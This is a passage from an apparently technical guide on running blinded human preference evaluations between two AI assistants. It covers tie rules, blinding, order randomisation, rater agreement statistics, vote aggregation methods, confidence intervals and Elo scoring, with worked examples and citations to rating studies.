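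Judge models have a related problem with forced choices. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) made two of them pick winners, their choices often flipped on questions where their own scores barely differed. Allowing ties may not fix this, since the judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tended to reject ties even when the responses were equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of votes from Arena, in which 30% to 40% were draws. They had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while how close the two models' ratings were made almost no difference to the chance of a draw. A draw on a simple factual question therefore tells us more about the question than about the models. If many of the company's 200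 prompts are like that, forcing raters to pick a winner on them will pull the overall win rate towards 50% and hide a larger difference on the rest.

Forced choice also needs a rule for raters who see no difference. Under both HelpSteer guidelines, they should prefer the shorter response. This rule is easy to follow, but it can bias the result. Suppose one vote in five is really a tie, the other votes split evenly, and the candidate gives the longer answer on 80% of prompts. If raters break ties at random, the win rate is 50%. If they choose the shorter answer, it falls to 44%, and the company may reject the candidate because of the tie-breaking rule. The company should instead ask raters to choose whichever answer they lean towards, however slightly.

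The option "Neither response is valid" is for pairs in which both responses are so poor that a preference between them would mean little. HelpSteer2 gives the example of a prompt asking what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. In HelpSteer3, Nvidia dropped a pair if even one rater chose this option, which suits a training set. If the company comparing the two assistants did the same, it would lose its hardest prompts and any evidence that both assistants fail on them. It could instead require a vote on every pair and add a box to tick if neither answer is good enough. This would keep all 1,000 votes and provide a little information about absolute quality, which paired choices lack.

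### When scores and choices conflict

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave scores and choices that matched 60% of the time. An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), collected scores from 1 to 7 and paired choices independently for the same responses, with ties possible in both formats. The scores and choices matched in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. In 45% of the comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In 14%, the two formats produced opposite winners, close to the 12% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found.

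The raters' explanations suggest that they noticed different things depending on the rating format. In one example, people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored the responses separately marked the dense one down heavily, partly because it seemed not to follow the instructions.

Such differences can change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues improved one version of a small model with feedback given as choices and another with feedback given as scores. They had people evaluate both versions against a third model. When people made paired choices, the version built on choices gained 11.2 percentage points over the original model, and the version built on scores gained 5.3. When people gave scores, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5 points respectively. These were weak models from 2023, but the company faces the same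 risk, so it should choose its format before it sees any votes.

In HelpSteer2, by contrast, differences in helpfulness scores correlated with preferences at 0.90. But each rater scored both responses and then compared them in the same sitting, so raters could make their answers consistent. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two questions measure the same thing.

Other studies did find more agreement on paired questions than on scores, though not for people judging text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people judging images agreed somewhat more in their choices than in their scores. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.37 for choices and 0.31 for scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a much larger gap for judge models, which barely disagreed about which response was better but often disagreed about what score to give it.

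### A first impression or a considered verdict

The average HelpSteer3 sample had about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes four minutes, before the rater checks or writes anything. The company has budgeted three minutes per vote. That is enough for the gym shoes example, but raters would have to skim a pair as long as those in HelpSteer3, and skimming probably favours answers with headings and lists. Paying per vote also encourages raters to rush, even without a time limit. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good work on a website where they could pay by the hour.

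Fact-checking can change a rater's verdict. After a minute with a search engine, a rater may judge the faulty explanation of the Electoral College unhelpful, even though the pupil might have found it helpful. Since the company wants to know how helpful its users find the answers, only its experts should look things up, not its main raters. Some users do check, though, and others find out later that the advice failed, so ratings made without searching reflect what people think as they read, but not a week later.

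Requiring a reason slows raters down and makes it harder to vote without reading the responses. It may also steer them towards the answer that is easier to defend. "Response 2 leaves out the date" is easier to justify than "Response 1 sounded kinder", especially in HelpSteer3, where the guidelines banned first-person statements such as "I think that". When a language model classified the reasons in HelpSteer2, 61% were about correctness and only 6% were about stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance, but raters may also have learned which reasons looked respectable. The company can limit this effect by asking for reasons on only a few votes, and only after the rater has voted.

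### Detailed or minimal guidelines

In 2022, Anthropic took almost the opposite approach to Nvidia's and left "helpful" largely undefined. Bai and colleagues reasoned that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They also hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, but roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so the data largely reflected those workers' understanding of "helpful".

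The main argument for detailed instructions is that they raise agreement. If all raters follow the rule about shorter responses, for example, they will agree on every tied pair, even though none of them perceives a difference. In practice, the gain may be modest. HelpSteer2's raters had long guidelines and worked examples, but their agreement was only moderate until the team removed outlying votes. Detail may also suit some criteria better than others. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, detailed instructions could bring a judge model closer to experts on correctness, while brief ones worked better for relevance.

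However, guidelines can replace the rater's own view of what is helpful with the view of whoever wrote them. HelpSteer3's instructions for code told raters to check for sufficient comments, and 38% of the reasons raters gave on code mentioned length or detail, compared with 31% on general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions, though code also differs from general prompts in other ways. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* provides a cleaner test. It taught some participants one of two rules for comparing paths, and their choices followed the rule more closely than those of untrained participants. When participants moved on to a different game, the simpler rule still affected their choices but the harder one did not, and people who had learned the harder rule reported more trouble concentrating. Long guidelines may therefore tire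 raters as well as shift their judgments.

For the company, the best compromise is to be specific about the task and silent about taste. Its whole instruction could read:

> You will see a message that someone sent to an AI assistant, and two answers. Imagine that you sent the message because you needed help. Read both answers, then choose the one you would find more helpful. Please don't look anything up or ask an AI. If you notice a mistake, give it as much weight as you would in everyday life. You must choose one answer. If they seem equal, choose the one you lean towards. If neither would be good enough for you, choose the better one and tick the box below.

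The first paragraph keeps the word "helpful" but puts the rater in the user's place, which should reduce the gap between the two wordings. The instruction doesn't mention length or format because the company wants to learn, among other things, whether people prefer seven steps to two sentences. Before the company pays for 1,000 votes, it should try the instruction on a dozen people and ask them afterwards what they took "helpful" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such interviews because a rater with an unusual reading of the word can pass every consistency test.

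## Blinding the raters and randomising the order

The company's instruction tells raters that an AI assistant wrote both answers. It doesn't tell them which assistant wrote which answer, or that one of the two may replace the other. Leaving this out is an example of blinding, which means hiding from raters any information that could sway their verdict. The company should hide five things:

| What to hide | How it could change a vote |
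|---|---|
| Which system wrote each response | Raters may favour a developer they admire, or expect a newer version to be better |
| Whether a person or an AI wrote it | Raters often mark text down when they believe an AI wrote it |
| What the company hopes to find | Raters may try to please whoever is paying them |
| Other raters' votes | Later raters may follow earlier ones, so five votes no longer represent five opinions |
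| The judge model's verdict | Raters may simply accept it, which makes the judge look better than it is |

The company can avoid revealing which answers it hopes will win without lying to raters. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, coaches and others who give advice as part of their job to compare advice from Reddit users with advice from two OpenAI models. They told these raters that their judgments would inform the design of advice-giving tools, which was true but didn't suggest which answers should win. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), 11 research assistants coded replies from doctors and from ChatGPT after training that never mentioned chatbots or AI. Staff or file names could also reveal which answers are the candidate's, so whoever answers raters' questions shouldn't know which ones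 they are, and the rating page shouldn't load a file called "candidate_017".

### The same text with and without an AI label

Experimenters measure the effect of an authorship label by showing different people the same text under different labels. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which of the two passages better matched the named style. One group saw no authorship labels, another saw the correct labels, and another saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

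| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Language models choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Among people, the gap between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points. Some of it may be due to Queneau's prestige, since the labels named him. The language models showed a similar bias when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but Haverals and Martin didn't run that check on people.

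A response can also match a style without being helpful. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, studied how useful people found advice, which is closer to the company's question. They showed people two pieces of advice on each of 20 dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column, one from the columnist and one from GPT-4, which had an example of the columnist's writing to imitate. People who didn't know the sources found GPT-4's advice more useful 53.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people who did. Disclosing the sources therefore changed which advice was rated more useful overall, although both figures are close to 50%.

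Experiments that used ratings instead of choices found effects of very different sizes. In *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025), people rated the same dating advice lower when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than another online worker. The gaps were 0.30 standard deviations for quality, 0.45 for effectiveness and 0.59 for authenticity. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues in which 6,282 participants found identical AI replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labels on short stories made almost no difference on average, partly because they shifted the ratings of readers with different attitudes to AI in opposite directions.

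One reason for the variation is that people don't always notice labels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on relationship advice. In the first, 31% of participants couldn't recall who the instructions said had written the advice, and among the rest, the label had no statistically significant effect on ratings of quality. In the second, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. Advice with the AI label then scored 0.26 standard deviations lower. The true author had a larger effect than the label in both experiments. Participants rated the AI's advice 0.41 standard deviations higher in the first and 0.53 higher in the second.

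None of this is a reason to hide from the company's raters that both answers come from an AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, in which an AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. The company's raters know there is no mixture. The names of the two assistants are still worth hiding, because doing so takes almost no effort and the words "new version" might win votes. These experiments don't show how many, because they compared AI with people rather than one assistant with another.

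### Showing raters the judge's verdict

A company that already has a judge model may want to show raters its verdict and ask them to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of help on a different task. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and picked the themes that applied from a fixed list, with five people on each excerpt. One group worked unaided. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a line of text, as a line of text that disclosed the AI source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

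In the unaided group, all five people chose only 8% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 38% when the answers were pre-highlighted. The share chosen by at least three people rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. People still accepted the suggestions when told that they came from an AI.

The rise in agreement from 8% to 38% doesn't show that accuracy improved. Agreement is evidence of accuracy when people reach their answers separately, because they are then unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. But five people who accept the same suggestion will agree whether it is right or wrong. Some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, but the experiment had no independent record of the correct themes, so we can't tell useful reminders from copying. The suggestions did change the findings. Most unaided people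 found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, while most of those who had seen GPT-4's text suggestions found it in 19. The help didn't save time, although people who received it felt more confident.

Using the assisted labels to test the model is a bigger problem. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the themes that people chose without adding others. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its text suggestions.

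The company could easily make this mistake. Suppose its judge prefers the seven-step answer about gym shoes, the rating page highlights that answer, and all five raters click it. When the company checks the judge against the human votes, it will find perfect agreement. It should therefore collect and lock the human votes before any rater sees the judge's verdict. Raters also shouldn't see one another's votes, because the earlier standard error calculation treats the five votes on a pair as separate opinions.

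### Left and right

Blinding hides which system wrote each answer. Randomising the order keeps either system from benefiting from its position, though raters can still see which answer is on the left. Suppose raters slightly favour the left answer, and the company hides the names but always puts the candidate on the left. The candidate's win rate will be too high even though the raters are blind. Randomising the order would fix that, but it wouldn't stop a rater who sees the names from voting for a favourite.

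The company can separate the two effects by comparing votes from each arrangement. Say the candidate wins 58% of votes on the left and 50% on the right. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a formula for this. Let *s* be the left answer's share of votes minus 50%, which is 8 points when the candidate is on the left and 0 when the current assistant is on the left.

- Effect of the system: (8 − 0)/2 = 4 points, so the candidate's win rate is 54%.
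- Effect of position: (8 + 0)/2 = 4 points, so the left answer wins 54% of the time.

Without random order, position bias is hard to distinguish from differences in response quality. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not say whether raters favoured the response they had read last or whether stronger models had appeared second more often. In HelpSteer3 the average preference was close to zero, which they took as a sign of low position bias, but uneven placement of stronger models can also cancel out a real bias.

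People seem to favour neither position when the order is random. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), they chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while three judge models all leaned towards it. Position may matter more when people are busy with something else. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected programmers' votes on pairs of code suggestions, shown one above the other in random order as they worked. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused the data but kept only votes for the second suggestion, because people might have accepted the first without looking at the other.

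The company's software should randomise which answer appears on the left for every vote, rather than once per pair, so that the same pair usually appears in both orders. It should also shuffle the order of each rater's 20 pairs, so that the same prompts don't always come last, when raters are most tired. If position has no effect, the left answer should win about half of the 1,000 votes, however much better one system is. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a share outside 47% to 53% would suggest that position is affecting the votes.

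Randomising the order makes votes cast by position random, but they still pull the result towards 50%. If one vote in ten is cast this way, a true win rate of 60% comes out as 59%. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image and video generators, discarded raters who chose the same side almost every time. If the company discarded anyone who chose one side at least 17 times out of 20, it would wrongly reject only about one careful rater in 400.

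### How raters see through the blinding

Responses can reveal which model wrote them even when the names are hidden. The most obvious case is a response that mentions the model or its developer, but habits of style are harder to deal with. Smith et al. (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, found it relatively straightforward to tell models apart by their text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained program told ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart from their text alone with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. Models from the same family were harder to separate, with 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of one Qwen model, where guessing would give 25%. The company's candidate may therefore be difficult to recognise if it is a new version of the current assistant, and easy if it comes from another developer.

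People are probably much worse at telling human work from AI work than a program trained on many labelled examples. Studies of art and poetry have found them close to chance. The raters in the study by Kumar and colleagues did better at identifying AI-written advice. They marked the models' answers as AI-generated far more often than the Reddit comments, though they also wrongly marked about one comment in five.

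But a rater doesn't need to know a system's name to recognise it. Someone who judges 20 pairs in which one answer is always long, with headings, and the other always short will soon notice that there are two authors. From then on they may vote for "the long one" out of habit. Refusals can have the same effect, if one assistant always declines with the same apology. Arena shows the models' names after each vote, so its regular visitors have a chance to learn each model's style. The company should reveal nothing until a rater has finished. (People who recognise a system can also vote for it on purpose, which is mostly a problem for public leaderboards.)

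Speed can also influence raters, who may prefer slower answers. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied blind votes on chatbot answers. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed onto the screen and 29% when the system replayed it from storage. Voters also called the replayed text less complete and more often incorrect. That 28-point gap is about twice the 13.7 points by which authorship labels moved people's choices between Queneau and GPT-4, yet many evaluators wouldn't think to control for speed. Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied the wait before a model began to answer. People who waited two seconds rated its output less thoughtful and useful than people who waited nine or 20, and participants often took a delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. *Copilot Arena* waits until both suggestions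 are ready before showing either. The company avoids the problem because it stores its answers in advance and can show both at once.

### Checking whether the blinding held

At the end of their study, Kumar and colleagues showed raters all the responses they had judged, still unlabelled, and asked which ones an AI had written. Asking earlier would have made raters look for clues. The answers showed that the blinding had partly failed. Raters still preferred the models' advice, so recognising it can't have put them off very much, though they might have liked it even more if they hadn't recognised it.

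The company could ask its raters which answer in each pair came from the newer assistant. Guessing would give 50% correct, so a clearly higher figure would mean that some raters can tell. Removing the votes with correct guesses to see whether the win rate changes can be badly misleading, because raters' guesses may depend on which answer they liked. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who loved an AI-generated picture tended to think a human had made it, though the study can't show whether the liking or the belief came first. The company's raters may similarly assume that the better answer is the newer one.

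Suppose the blinding is perfect and nobody can recognise either assistant. The candidate wins 60% of votes, and raters guess 70% of the time that the answer they preferred came from the newer assistant. People who voted for the candidate will then guess correctly more often than people who voted against it. If the company removes every vote with a correct guess, the candidate's win rate falls from 60% to 39%.

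It is safer to have raters guess on pairs they haven't voted on. With eight such pairs, someone guessing at random has a 4% chance of getting seven or more right. The company can then compare the win rate among raters who do that well with the win rate among the rest. Which response a rater likes can still affect their guesses, so this test isn't perfect either. The cleanest check is to tell a random group of raters the true names and see whether their votes differ from those of the blind group. If they don't, it matters little whether the blind raters recognised anything. As with the test of question wording, 200 votes per group on the same 40 pairs would reliably reveal only a large difference.

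### What should stay visible

When an answer gives away which system wrote it, the company should remove only what identifies the system without helping the user, such as its name or version number, and leave everything else as it would appear in the product. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also removes, where possible, each model's typical formatting and style. For the company this would be a mistake, because its users will see the headings and numbered steps, and these are part of why they find an answer clear or tiresome. If the company turns the seven steps about gym shoes into a plain paragraph, it will learn which paragraph people prefer, but neither assistant would have sent that paragraph. The company can estimate statistically afterwards how much of a win is due to formatting. A few prompts, such as "Who made you?",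 can't be blinded at all, and the company should report them separately.

Raters should also see failed responses. The same protocol drops a prompt if a model produces no response, and acknowledges that this could bias the result. Suppose the candidate times out on ten of the 200 prompts and wins 54% of the votes on the rest. If the company drops those ten, it will report a win rate of 54%. If it shows raters the error message a user would have seen, and they all prefer the other answer, the win rate will be 51%.

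Waiting time is harder to handle. Showing both answers at once lets raters compare the text fairly, but they won't know if the candidate takes 20 seconds longer to reply. Chen and Zhu found that waiting led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. Raters who see both answers after the same wait can't detect that effect, so the company would have to measure it in the product with real users.

Whether to hide AI authorship also depends on what users will know. If the company were comparing its assistant with human support staff, a blind test would show whose text people find more helpful. But if customers will see the reply labelled as AI-written, their reaction to the label is part of how helpful they find the reply. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the 46.8% from people who knew the source would be a better forecast for those customers than the 53.7% from people who didn't.

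## Checking agreement and turning votes into a score

The candidate won 540 of the 1,000 votes, or 54%. Before switching assistants, the company needs to know how much its raters agreed with one another and how much the 54% might change with different prompts and raters.

### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is the share of response pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. With five raters per response pair, the company can compare their verdicts two at a time, which gives ten comparisons. All ten agree if the raters are unanimous, six agree if they split four to one, and four agree if they split three to two. Suppose two raters agree 65% of the time across all 200 response pairs.

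Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 65% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If raters chose the candidate 54% of the time without looking at the answers, two of them would both choose it 0.54 × 0.54 = 29.2% of the time, and both choose the current assistant 0.46 × 0.46 = 21.2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 50.3%, and

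> kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.650 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) ≈ 0.30

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. The company's figure is somewhat below the 0.40 that Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached on paired choices.

Strictly, Cohen's kappa compares two particular raters who judged the same items. The company has 50 raters who each judged 20 pairs, so any two of them have only one or two pairs in common. Krippendorff's alpha suits this design better because it pools the votes of any number of raters and doesn't require every rater to judge every pair. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Here that is 1 − 0.350/0.497, which is again about 0.30.

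Both statistics depend on how the company labels the votes. Suppose the candidate had won 90% of votes and two raters agreed on 85% of pairs. With the labels "candidate" and "current assistant", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.17. If the company had instead called the answers in each pair "A" and "B" at random, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. The difference arises because the first calculation counts the agreement expected from the raters' shared preference for the candidate as chance. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the labels and the raw agreement rate.

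### How ties and filters change the figure

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) asked six colleagues to judge 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. One colleague agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers left that person out. The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. Two people can see the same small difference between answers and disagree only about whether it is big enough to count. The researchers didn't ask why anyone called a tie, so they couldn't check whether this had happened.

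The choice of labels also makes the figures of 0.47 and 0.68 overstate how well the annotators agreed. The researchers labelled each verdict with the name of the model that wrote the preferred answer. With six models and a tie, there were seven labels, which makes chance agreement look rare, but only three verdicts were possible on any one pair. If two annotators agreed on 56% of verdicts, as the alpha of 0.47 implies, then the labels "first", "second" and "tie" would give an alpha of about 0.32. By the same reasoning, two annotators who both picked a side chose the same answer about three times in four, which is a kappa of about 0.5 if they would agree half the time by chance. Ties still account for much of the disagreement.

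Forced choice keeps such disagreements out of the company's data, so its kappa is not comparable with one from a study that allowed ties.

HelpSteer3's raters appear to agree far better, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but Nvidia calculated this figure after removing votes. Weighted kappa penalises small differences between grades lightly and large ones heavily. Each pair received three to five votes, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest together, as they had for HelpSteer2. If those three were more than two points apart, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, they dropped the pair. Otherwise, they averaged the three votes and rounded the result.

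If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would match, so keeping the three most similar votes would always produce perfect agreement. The effect is almost as strong on Nvidia's six-grade scale. If five raters chose grades at random, keeping the closest three votes would give a weighted kappa of about 0.89, the same as the published figure. With three random raters, the rule would drop 72% of the pairs, and the rest would have a weighted kappa of about 0.83.

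Nvidia's raters were not choosing at random. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of how well a model recognises the better response, and models trained on random labels could not have done that. The agreement figure of 0.89 is not evidence that the raters were careful, because careless raters could have produced the same figure after the filtering. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for their high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The company should calculate agreement from all its votes before it removes any.

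### What low agreement can mean

A kappa of 0.30 could have several causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | Typical sign | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless raters | A few people disagree with almost everyone and fail known-answer items | Replace those raters and collect new votes |
| A vague question | Raters explain "helpful" in different ways, and new wording raises agreement | Rewrite the question |
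| Near-equal responses | Raters change their own votes when they see the pair again | Accept that the difference is small |
| Different tastes | Raters repeat their own votes but consistently differ from others | Report the groups separately |

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a similar list, but groups unclear guidelines and poor raters together as problems with task design. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that undermined researchers' earlier view that most disagreement was error. The study found that people's disagreements about whether one sentence followed from another persisted as the researchers collected more ratings.

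Studies of offensive language give the most direct evidence that careful people disagree. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), people labelled social media posts and highlighted the words that justified their choice. People who chose different labels still highlighted similar words, with an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for people who chose the same label. Inattentive readers would be unlikely to pick out the same words. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined disagreements in a dataset of sexist posts and judged 76% of them to be valid, mostly because more than one label was defensible. People probably disagree more about whether a post is offensive than about whether advice on gym shoes is helpful, so the company's own share of valid disagreements may be lower.

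A study can learn more about why raters disagree by showing some of them the same pairs again a few days later. If all raters had the same taste and only made occasional mistakes, they would agree with their own earlier votes about as often as with other people's. If they instead repeat their own votes 85% of the time but agree with others only 65% of the time, much of the disagreement comes from something stable about each person, which could be taste or a personal reading of the question. Interviews can help separate those two.

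### Majority vote, averaging and Dawid–Skene

With five votes on a pair, the company can record only the winner or the share of votes each response received. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the candidate wins 120 prompts by three votes to two and loses the other 80 by five votes to none. It wins 60% of prompts but only 36% of votes. Majority voting measures how often most raters prefer the candidate, while averaging the vote shares measures how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer it on a randomly chosen prompt. A company that serves individual users should care more about the average.

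A majority vote also discards any perspective that the outvoted raters share. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that the people whose experience matters most to a judgment may be rare on crowdwork websites, in which case other raters will consistently outvote them.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) averaged votes in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* because their annotators agreed only about 70% of the time. They declared a tie when two models' averages were close, using a threshold of 0.2 for models from the same family and 0.1 for others. They chose these thresholds after looking at how their annotators disagreed, but fixing them beforehand would be safer, since a wider threshold can turn a narrow win into a tie.

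Both methods give a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene model tries to do better by estimating how often each rater makes mistakes, even though nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised it for patient records, which contain errors of measurement. For the company's votes it would work like this:

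1. Guess which response in each pair is better from the votes. If four of five raters chose the candidate, start with a probability of 80%.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each rater's error rates, meaning how often they choose the candidate when it is probably better and how often when it is probably worse.
3. Update the probability for each pair, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
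4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters who are right 60% of the time choose the candidate, and two who are right 90% of the time choose the current assistant. A majority vote favours the candidate. But if the two assistants were equally likely to be better before the vote, the Dawid–Skene model gives odds of (0.6/0.4)³ to (0.9/0.1)², or about 3.4 to 81, that the candidate is better, which is a 4% chance.

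Dawid–Skene needs many votes from each rater. After 20 votes, an estimate of someone's accuracy has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the company could easily mistake an average rater for a good one. *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from several judge models, reports that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items as its own method to be equally accurate. Some pairs are also harder than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses Dawid–Skene to score the reliability of people who vote on AI responses, and argues that the scores don't unfairly penalise those who happened to get ambiguous pairs. But as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, Dawid–Skene has no term for an item's difficulty, so it can protect those raters only partly. An alternative called GLAD has one. The company can reduce the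 problem by assigning pairs to raters at random.

More seriously, the model assumes that one response in each pair is truly better. Suppose four of the five raters on every pair like detail and choose the longer answer 90% of the time, and the fifth likes brevity and chooses the shorter answer 90% of the time. The candidate writes the longer answer on 80% of prompts.

| Method | Candidate's win rate |
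|---|---|
| Average of all votes | 64% |
| Majority vote on each pair | 77% |
| Dawid–Skene | 80% |

The model estimates that people who like brevity are wrong 90% of the time, so it counts their vote for a short answer as evidence that the long one is better. This would be right if they had mixed up the buttons. But if they simply like short answers, and one user in five is like them, 64% is the right figure for the company.

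In practice, the choice of method may make less difference. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) applied majority voting and Dawid–Skene to people's judgments of 60 pairs of texts about immigration. The two sets of verdicts agreed moderately well, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen contested pairs. The company should use the average for its headline result, and it could use Dawid–Skene to find raters whose votes are worth checking.

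### How noise pulls win rates towards 50%

Averaging doesn't remove random mistakes. Suppose people really prefer the candidate 70% of the time, but 20% of verdicts flip at random because someone misread an answer or clicked the wrong side. The candidate keeps 80% of the votes it deserves and gains 20% of the votes it doesn't, so its measured win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. In general, if a share *e* of verdicts flips,

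> measured win rate = 50% + (1 − 2*e*) × (true win rate − 50%)

Random flips of this kind don't change which system is ahead, as long as fewer than half the verdicts flip. But they shrink the lead, in this case from 20 points to 12, so the company would need almost three times as many votes to detect it as reliably.

Whether the company should reverse the formula and report the larger number depends on why its raters disagree. If every disagreement is a mistake, an agreement rate of 65% implies that about 23% of verdicts flip, and the candidate is really better on about 57% of prompts. If every disagreement reflects taste, no verdicts have flipped and the true win rate is 54%. The company can't tell from the votes alone which case is closer to the truth, so it should report 54% and mention that careless voting may have made the difference look smaller.

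### How certain is 54%?

If the 1,000 votes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50.9% to 57.1%. Since the whole interval is above 50%, the candidate seems to have won.

But the votes are not independent, because they come in groups of five on the same prompt. In an example from *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), people have a 90% chance of preferring one model's answer on a particular prompt. Five votes on that prompt will nearly all go the same way, but they help very little in predicting the votes on the next prompt.

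The amount of overlap depends on the correlation between votes on the same prompt. For the company, this correlation is about 0.3, the same as its kappa, because both measure how much more alike two votes on the same pair are than two votes on different pairs. With five votes per prompt, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. The standard error rises to 2.3 points, and the interval widens to between 49.4% and 58.6%. Because that range includes 50%, the apparent win is no longer clear.

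The company can also get the wider interval without a formula by using a clustered bootstrap. It draws 200 prompts at random from its 200, with repeats allowed, and takes all five votes on each. It calculates the win rate, repeats the process 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Casu and colleagues grouped their data by prompt in this way.

Votes by the same person are also correlated. If raters' personal leanings typically shift their win rates by ten points, as in the earlier example, the company's interval becomes roughly 48.7% to 59.3%. Public arenas often can't correct for this. Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, for example, publishes its votes without user identifiers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of those votes in *What Wins a Vote?* and acknowledge that their intervals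 treat every vote as independent. If some visitors voted many times, those intervals are probably too narrow.

### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo points

With only two assistants, a win rate is all the company needs. If it later adds a third, it will have three win rates and may want one score per system. The Bradley–Terry model provides this. It gives each system a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

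> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Leaderboards usually multiply them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale familiar from chess. A lead of 400 points then means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. For the company's candidate,

> 400/ln 10 × ln(0.54/0.46) ≈ 28 points

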